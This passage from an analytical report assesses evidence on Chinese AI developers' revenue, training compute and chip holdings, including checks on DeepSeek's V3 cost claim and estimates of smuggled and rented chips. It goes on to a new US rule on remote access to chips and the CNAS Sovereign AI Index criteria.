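Meituan is best known for food delivery, so a list limited to AI companies would miss it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan's LongCat-2.0 matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases from about five months earlier. The Chinese state's list of registered services could help researchers find other developers like Meituan.

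The state institutes are the hardest group to assess. They have no shareholders to report to and little revenue, so they have no equivalent of the financial records that are most informative about Z.ai or MiniMax. Their research papers may describe the hardware used for one model, but not an institute's total hardware or budget.

### Which evidence to trust

Open weights are the most reliable evidence because outsiders can check a model's size and design and, with enough hardware, test it. But the weights don't show how much data or compute went into training. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, but Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on.

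Stock-exchange filings are the best evidence on developers' finances, since auditors check the annual accounts and regulators can punish false statements. They are most useful for companies that specialise in AI, because the accounts of a broader company such as Tencent also cover games and advertising. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not listed.

Technical reports contain more information about training than filings do. Nobody audits the reports, but outsiders can at least check whether the figures in a report are consistent with one another.

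Procurement notices are a promising source for the state institutes, because public bodies usually have to publish what they intend to buy. Private companies don't, but loan records can fill part of that gap. Business Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China* described how Reuters found up to 764 servers and modules in a central-bank registry of equipment pledged for loans. One entry listed 128 servers with 1,024 chips and a combined speed of 989 petaFLOP per second. That is close to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for each chip, about the rated speed of an H100. The H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, has a similar rating, so the entry doesn't show whether the chips were banned.

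The records also don't show who used the servers. Many were at a Shanghai data centre associated with a Tencent project, but Tencent denied developing, owning or operating it. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* reported that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary ordered 440 systems with Nvidia Blackwell chips for $1.52 billion, but the documents don't identify the end users.

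Job advertisements show what a company wants to do, but rarely on what scale. Leaks rank last as evidence because outsiders often can't tell whether a document is genuine or complete. But they may be the only source for an unlisted company's total number of chips.

### What 1,604 job postings revealed

For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. A company has to describe the skills it needs, so its advertisements can reveal its hardware and plans. One of the researchers or an AI model translated the postings. Epoch AI published the study in a newsletter for its researchers' more informal views.

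In one job posting, ByteDance sought an engineer to improve the software that runs its language models, using tools made for Nvidia chips. In another, it gave priority to applicants with experience of chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than Z.ai's largest.

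Wu and colleagues guessed from these and other postings that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. (Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text.) The postings contained no quantities, so they couldn't estimate the share of work done on each type of chip.

The postings also showed start-ups moving from rented to owned hardware. MiniMax wanted staff to help build its own data centres, DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot was combining public cloud services with its own sites. None of the postings revealed how much compute the companies rented abroad.

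Some of the findings agree with financial reports, which are better evidence. Most of Z.ai's sales jobs involved selling to businesses, while most of MiniMax's involved marketing. The reports show that in 2025 Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue by running models on customers' own infrastructure, whereas MiniMax earned about 70% from consumer products.

The study's comparison of required work experience depends more on how it treats postings that state no requirement. If those postings count as zero, American developers asked for 5.5 years on average and Chinese developers for 1.6. Among postings that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, which cuts the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1.

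DeepSeek had only 47 job postings, so the study provides much less evidence about it than about larger employers. A company that hires through personal contacts or universities could advertise even fewer jobs. The sample also excluded Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the state institutes, so it can't show whether they use the same mix of chips.

### How much the companies earn

Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (October 2026) covers the same six companies and puts their combined AI revenue at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) gives the totals as $11 billion and $105 billion a year.

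张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a Chinese press account of the report, lists the figures by company. The research firm Rhodium Group had published its own estimates nearly three weeks earlier, and Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) and 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reported them.

| Company | Epoch AI, annualised revenue | Rhodium, annualised revenue |
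|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |

Rhodium's total of $10.7 billion also includes Kuaishou. The two totals are close, but they aren't fully independent, because both rely on company statements and press reports. They differ most on DeepSeek. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* traces the higher figure for DeepSeek's revenue to a September report in The Information, a technology news site. Rhodium calculated that investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue. The higher figure would halve that to about 82 times.

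Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it can be far above what a growing company has earned in a year. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, while its total revenue for 2025 was $106 million.

The totals also depend on what counts as AI revenue. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover payments for access to models. Alibaba reported $1.824 billion from all AI-related products in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about $7.3 billion a year. Using that broader figure would raise the total for the six companies from $11 billion to about $16 billion.

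A developer's revenue is an especially poor guide to how widely people use its open models. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August, other companies began selling access to it within hours on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Twenty days later, 26 competitors were selling it, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens had fallen from 88% to 22%, although total use had grown by 17%. According to 张, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

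More detail is available on two start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, because they had to disclose their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026), MiniMax's consumer products had about 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only 1.77 million paid. After direct costs, MiniMax kept less than 5% of its revenue from these products, compared with 69% for its business services.

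Capital spending is a better sign of future compute. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) surveyed 13 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Z.ai and MiniMax. It put combined capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

Even capital spending figures can leave out a lot. In the second quarter, Tencent reported 59 billion yuan of capital spending, but it also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it recorded under operating cash flow. If the prepayments were all for additional hardware or computing services, the capital spending figure would leave out 46% of the total.

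State investment also makes it harder to separate private developers from state programmes. State funds and related institutions provided about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, and 47% in chips and servers. A start-up can have state investors without being a government project, so a count of sovereign AI programmes would need a rule for how much state money or control qualifies. Rhodium Group expects further state support to go mainly to chips rather than frontier developers.

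### Checking DeepSeek's $5.6 million claim

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, with a technical report that put the model's training cost at about $5.6 million. According to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The H800 has a similar rated speed to the H100 but slower links to other chips.

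DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for training. This would cost $5.58 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and take about 57 days on 2,048 chips.

An independent estimate of the arithmetic can show whether the reported hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the rule of about six operations per parameter per token:

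6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The reported GPU-hours equal about 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds. Each chip therefore had to perform about 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, or a third of the H800's rated 16-bit speed. That fraction is normal for a well-run cluster. Epoch AI assumed 40% for Llama 2-70B, and Huawei reported 30% for a Pangu Ultra run on its own chips.

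DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's rated speed, so the training needed only about 17% of the rated 8-bit speed. If DeepSeek had claimed to use only 250,000 GPU-hours, the chips would have had to run at nearly twice that rated speed, which is impossible.

The check is fairly loose. Anyone can confirm the model's size from its open weights, but the token count and GPU-hours are DeepSeek's own figures. If DeepSeek had actually used 28 trillion tokens, the same GPU-hours would imply 63% of the rated 16-bit speed, or 31% of the 8-bit speed, which would be harder to achieve but not impossible.

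The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier research and other experiments, as OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that the final run may take a fifth or less of a development programme's total compute. If that was true of V3, the programme used at least 14 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $28 million at the same rental price.

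Salaries and hardware purchases would be extra. The servers in the loan registry had eight chips each and a declared value of up to $450,000. At that price, enough servers for 2,048 chips would cost about $115 million, before the building and network equipment. DeepSeek could use them for later models too, so only part of that cost should be attributed to V3. But a developer without access to a similar cluster could not have reproduced V3 by spending $5.6 million on equipment.

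The $5.6 million figure for one DeepSeek training run is also not comparable with OpenAI's projected spending of about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, which covers a year of experiments.

### The same check on newer models

Cunningham applied the same rule to Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is almost exactly the EU's threshold. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the total would be 33 times as high.

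Meituan didn't name its chips, but it said they had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. This rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series, which have at least 112 gigabytes. The older 910B, with 64 gigabytes, is a likely candidate. Assuming Meituan used the 910B, Cunningham estimates that 50,000 chips would have needed about 33 days.

This makes Meituan's claim technically plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported its GPU-hours, so outsiders could calculate how efficiently its chips ran. Meituan has not disclosed how long its training run took, so Cunningham had to assume the chips' efficiency.

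For Kimi K3, Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens. If it used as many as Meituan, the total would be about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (Cunningham gives 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>). With 20 trillion tokens it would be 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and with 60 trillion, 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. All these figures are above the EU's threshold and well below New York's, although New York also counts the compute for later training. A range can therefore sometimes show whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold, even when the developer withholds an important number.

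### How many chips DeepSeek has

The leaked transcript is the most specific source on DeepSeek's whole fleet. It purports to record a meeting between the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors on 20 May 2026, and it spread online in July.

DeepSeek has not confirmed that the online account of what Liang told investors is genuine, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fortune (2026) carried Bloomberg's report on 25 July. The report said that DeepSeek had paused a second round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated that accounts of his remarks had appeared online. This is good evidence that a meeting took place, but it doesn't confirm the numbers in the account.

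| Claim about DeepSeek's chips | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s for V3 | DeepSeek's technical report | Plausible, but covers one training run |
| About 30,000 H20s | Estimate used by Pilz and colleagues | Unconfirmed; possibly at several sites |
| Thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips | The Information, citing six people | Disputed |
| Equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips | Leaked transcript | Unconfirmed |
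| Allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips | Leaked transcript | Unconfirmed, and may not all have arrived |

According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek had received most of its computing resources in the two months before the meeting. If so, it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H-series chips in early 2026. This is compatible with the H20 estimate. An H20 is about a seventh as fast as an H100, so 30,000 of them equal about 4,300 H100s, and the V3 cluster would bring the total to about 6,300. But the H series includes both chips, and it is unclear from the transcript which one Liang used as the unit.

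Liang reportedly also said that DeepSeek had matched the results of leading American developers with a twentieth, or 5%, of their computing power. But if the 20,000 are H100 equivalents, DeepSeek had only about 1% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Liang may have been comparing the compute used to train similar models rather than total compute.

According to the transcript, the 16,000 Huawei chips are equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but estimates eight to ten to one for training frontier models. By his estimate, the Huawei chips could process roughly 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, DeepSeek's larger model, and more with the smaller V4 Flash. DeepSeek's customers probably need 3 to 10 trillion a day. It is therefore plausible that the allocation is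 for serving customers, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips.

The smuggling claim is harder to test. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* reported that dealers had allegedly dismantled servers in Southeast Asia and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the data centres described. Separately, Mint's *Alice Huang's China links* reported that investors in DeepSeek's second funding round had promised the company Blackwell chips, but that it was unclear whether any had arrived.

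Adding these claims together could also count the same chips twice. Five thousand Blackwell chips would equal about 12,700 H100s, and the Huawei allocation would equal about 10,000 by Liang's ratio. The leaked total of 20,000 could include one, both or neither of these.

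## Estimates of China's total AI compute

National estimates can also count the same chip twice, and they differ in which chips they include. Published estimates for the end of 2025 range from just over 1 million H100e to 2.8 million. The lowest is from Epoch AI, which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e. In ChinaTalk's pair of 2026 articles, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria reached 2.8 million by adding up the chips that China had bought, made, smuggled or rented, and Nick Corvino reached the same total by estimating how many chips China's AI workloads would need. A Chinese government figure converts to about 1.6 million.

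### Legal imports

Zakaria trusts the figure for legal imports most, because the sellers are listed companies whose filings cover their sales to China. US export rules determined which chips they could sell. After the Commerce Department restricted Nvidia's A100 in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the limits. The department restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced them with the much slower H20. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 too. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

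| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | | About 1.97 million | About 460,000 |

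The H20 makes up three-quarters of these chips but less than half of their H100e, although Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, legal imports would rise to about 1.7 million H100e and his total for China to about 4.1 million. The higher total may be closer to China's capacity for running models, but it would greatly overstate its capacity for training them.

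Nvidia's H200, which has the same rated speed as an H100, could quickly change the total. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. These chips would more than double China's legal imports. Anyone compiling a total would have to decide whether chips in Hong Kong already count as China's, since Epoch AI's category covers mainland customers but US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

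### Domestic chips

Zakaria estimates that ten Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Huawei accounts for 701,000 of these, from about 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, had sold about 470,000 much slower chips, equal to only 70,500 H100e. The total is probably slightly low because some of the smaller designers' figures stop at June 2025.

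Rated speed may overstate the domestic chips' performance. Zakaria's figures imply that a 910C is 77% as fast as an H100, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek researchers found that it performs only 60% as well. Using 60% would lower the estimate for the 910C fleet from 499,000 H100e to 390,000 and the domestic total by about 12%.

Output has grown since. Tom's Hardware expected Huawei to produce 1.6 million chips in 2026, more than Zakaria's total for the previous two years. It expected about 1 million more from Alibaba and Baidu and 300,000 from Cambricon. Huawei's 1.6 million chips would equal about 540,000 H100e if they were all 910Bs and 1.2 million if they were all 910Cs, so the number of chips is a poor guide to compute without the mix of models.

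Manufacturing capacity is an even looser guide. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC used all that capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. But each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and China's shortage of it probably keeps output far lower.

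### Reconciling ChinaTalk with Epoch AI

| Source of chips | ChinaTalk's estimate, H100e | ChinaTalk's range | In Epoch AI's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million | Yes |
| Huawei | 0.70 million | 0.56–1.10 million for all domestic chips | Yes |
| Other domestic designers | 0.20 million | Included in the row above | No |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.35 million | No |
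| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60–1.80 million | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The legal imports and Huawei chips total 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of 20 million, close to Epoch AI's "just over 5%". The two estimates are not independent, because Zakaria took most of those figures from Epoch AI. The other 1.7 million H100e comes from the three categories that Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out.

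The two sources also nearly agree on hosted compute. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million H100e, or about 9% of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100e make up roughly a third of China's total compute. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, or 10% of the world's supply.

Zakaria's overall range runs almost exactly from the sum of the four lower limits to the sum of the four upper limits. The total could therefore be near 4.8 million only if legal imports, domestic production, smuggling and renting were all near the top of their ranges. If the errors are unrelated, that is very unlikely, and a proper 90% interval would be narrower.

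ChinaTalk concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, although 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh. China's 2.8 million includes chips rented from foreign cloud companies, so comparing it with an American total based on ownership would count many of those chips for both countries.

### The Chinese government's figure

*China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an article from China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, gives an official total of 1.59 million petaFLOP per second (1,590 exaFLOP per second) at the end of 2025. The figure comes from the National Data Administration's *Digital China Development Report 2025*, released in June 2026. The state news agency Xinhua specified that it refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

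An H100's ordinary 16-bit speed is about 1 petaFLOP per second, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100e. Nvidia also advertises double that speed for calculations that skip some zeros. If data-centre operators reported the higher speed, the total would be about 0.8 million H100e.

The official figure covers computing facilities in China, so the closest comparison is with ChinaTalk's total before renting, which is 1.37 million H100e without smuggled chips and 1.82 million with them. The official figure of 1.6 million falls between the two. Operators may have declared some of their smuggled chips, or the official figure may include older hardware that Zakaria did not count.

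The official figures have grown suspiciously fast. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reported 788 exaFLOP per second for June 2025 and an IDC forecast of 1,037 for the end of the year. The official year-end figure was 53% above that forecast and twice the June figure. The six-month increase equals about 800,000 H100e, almost as much as Zakaria's estimate of all the domestic chips supplied by then. Legal H20 imports had largely stopped, so new chips alone probably can't explain the increase. The government may have counted existing facilities it had previously missed, or changed its definition.

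*我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reported that the national platform could monitor 857 exaFLOP per second in December 2025, or 54% of the year-end total. Officials must have counted the rest in another way. The industry ministry later gave a total of 1,882 exaFLOP per second for March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). If the agencies behind the two totals use the same definition, capacity grew by 18% in three months.

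### Working backwards from demand

Corvino started with the work that Chinese AI systems do and estimated how many chips it would take. He estimated that running models would take 237,000 H100e working continuously. The largest category is business customers using models through an API (a connection between a model and other software), at 50,000. To get this figure, he scaled up OpenAI's disclosures about its largest customers to the whole American market and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% as large. He assigned another 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial systems, the figure he was least confident about.

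Chips that serve users are sometimes idle, for example at night. Corvino assumed that they work 55% of the time, so doing the work of 237,000 H100e running continuously requires about 431,000 H100e of installed chips.

For training, he began with DeepSeek's reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3 and raised it by half, because he suspects Chinese developers of understating their compute. After adding other developers, failed runs and research, he estimated 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed training clusters operate for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours per chip, so training would require about 128,000 H100e.

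Together, the two uses take about 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because many are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The two analysts did not share their results until they had finished, but the results would not have agreed if Corvino had made a different guess within his range. Their agreement therefore adds little confidence in the supply count.

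The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs, and Corvino's 20% allows for idle training chips again. If 20% is the share of chips in use at any moment, the calculation should divide the number in use by 20%. That number is 237,000 for running models plus an average of about 34,000 for training, which would give a total of only 1.4 million.

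Corvino also defines the 20% as a share of the chips China has purchased, whereas Zakaria's 2.8 million includes more than 1 million rented chips. The 1.8 million chips that China bought, made or smuggled are a closer comparison. Corvino's estimate would match that figure only if about 31% of the fleet were in use, which is just outside his range.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers try to avoid creating records, so researchers have to work from the cases that prosecutors and journalists discover. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using this estimate instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000 would raise the total for China to just over 3 million.

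Epoch AI based one estimate on chips that left legitimate supply chains. Its list of alleged cases totals about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for 89% of that. In the larger case, US prosecutors say that people at the server maker Supermicro helped divert servers from orders worth about $2.5 billion. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China. No court has convicted the defendants.

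The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's list includes the missing 50,000, which equal about 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips. If the missing GPUs are in another country and serve Chinese customers remotely, they should be counted as rented chips instead.

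The researchers guessed what share of smuggled chips investigators and journalists had found. Their central guess was 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, each known chip represents four smuggled chips. At 10% it represents ten, and at 80% only 1.25. After the researchers allowed for false or exaggerated allegations, this method gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

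The other estimate was based on sales inside China. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year, which they thought could be from about 200 to 12,000. This gave 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two estimates overlap, but the evidence for both may include some of the same chips.

Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from the type of chip. Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. ChinaTalk also treated CNAS's estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 as 140,000 H100e. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to only 103,000 H100e, because about a third of the chips were slower A100s.

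A single court case can change these estimates substantially. When the Supermicro charges became public, Zakaria raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because there was more evidence of smuggling, not because more chips had been smuggled.

Prices can show that banned chips are scarce in China, but not how many have arrived. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that cost about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million there in October 2026.

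### Chips rented abroad

Rented compute is the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. Zakaria listed known overseas projects, the most important being a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle. He gave each project a range of possible sizes and added an allowance for unreported projects. His estimate was 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives much wider bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is the amount available to rent worldwide. It starts with the 20 million H100e sold since 2022. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and removing the chips that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million. Further deductions for other owners leave 9 million.

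Chinese companies could have rented all 9 million only if no one else had rented any. King's lower bound comes from press reports of deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that bound if those reports are accurate.

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud company, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips equal about 38,000 H100e. Tom's Hardware reported that Tencent also had a deal with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia. If those are all Blackwell chips, they equal about 250,000 H100e, a quarter of Zakaria's estimate for all Chinese renting at the end of 2025.

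Moonshot was in talks to rent clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in Europe to run its models. The White House had earlier said that Moonshot used Blackwell chips at a site in Thailand. ByteDance and Alibaba were seeking long leases similar to Tencent's.

A signed contract doesn't show how many chips a company is using. Many Chinese customers reserve capacity for five to seven years, and some of it may be in data centres still under construction. A count for a given date would need to separate reserved, installed and active chips.

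The four major American cloud providers have not published what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would tell Zakaria when asked. They also can't always see the final user, because a smaller cloud company or a foreign subsidiary may in turn rent the chips to someone else.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia, although Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays in communicating with distant data centres. Most communication during training is between chips in the same cluster, so those connections should matter much more than the distance to China. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

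### The US rule on overseas access

For years, Chinese companies appeared free to rent advanced chips that they couldn't buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology.

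*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export-control rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, changed that on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies "a significant volume" of compute. The rule also covers companies with a Chinese parent and companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

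The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). 750 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take more than a year to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Tencent's deal in Japan is about 50 times the threshold.

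The agency adds up capacity across data centres that operate as one system. A company could rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, but these would be of little use for training a single large model. Commercial recommender systems are exempt. That could matter for ByteDance, which uses them to choose videos, because a supplier would have to know which chips ByteDance uses for recommendations and which for language models.

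Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement but must report monthly.

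These duties should create some of the records that ChinaTalk and King lacked. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep evidence of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on whether Chinese companies own or control them. Most of this information will stay with the companies or the US government, so independent researchers may see little of it.

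The rule's legal basis is disputed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the agency now claims its rules have prohibited this kind of renting since 2023, although they did not mention it expressly. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable. The agency had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over cloud access. That support suggests the agency doubted its existing powers.

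The House of Representatives passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had still not passed it in mid-November, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### First effects

Before the rule, Chinese companies had tried to reserve overseas capacity, and Nvidia had told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that some sellers would not supply GPUs to a neocloud that planned to rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies.

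Sellers had put thousands of B300s on the market, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Asian data centres were looking for American tenants, and B300 rental prices had fallen by about 7% in a month. Some of that fall may have come before the rule, which had been in force for only a week.

If Chinese customers lose access to these chips, estimates based on use will fall, but Epoch AI's ownership share for China will not change because the same owners will still have the hardware. Some companies may also turn to smuggling, which would move part of China's compute from contracts that a cloud company could disclose to transactions that everyone involved wants to hide.

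Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If the government publishes these disclosures, researchers could check their estimates for Malaysia, one of the main locations of Chinese offshore compute. They would still need customer records to tell which chips Chinese companies were using.

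## The Sovereign AI Index and the regions it covers

Governments outside the United States and China also pay for AI chips, models and datasets, and the Sovereign AI Index lists their projects. In August 2026 CNAS counted 185 projects, using data up to June. The total is now 184, and CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a commentary on the new data, places the projects in 67 countries and the European Union.

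The first edition had 139 projects as of January 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by one of the index's three authors. The total has since grown by 45, but only 41 new projects date from the first half of 2026, so at least four of the additions must be older projects that the first edition left out.

### What counts as a sovereign AI project

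CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the methodology document, sets three criteria, and a project must meet all of them:

- Material government support. There must be a formal document, such as a law, contract or signed agreement, and also a contribution, such as money, land, tax credits or computing time.
- Sovereign intent. The project must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset for national security, the economy, or the country's culture and languages.
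- Substantive AI deployment. The government must put a non-trivial amount into computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset.

Neither a minister's praise for a start-up nor a contract for ready-made commercial AI services qualifies. Facilities already running before December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, count only if they later received new investment or upgrades for AI.

A project with a published budget counts only if the government contributes at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. CNAS set these thresholds low so that small projects in poorer countries would be included.

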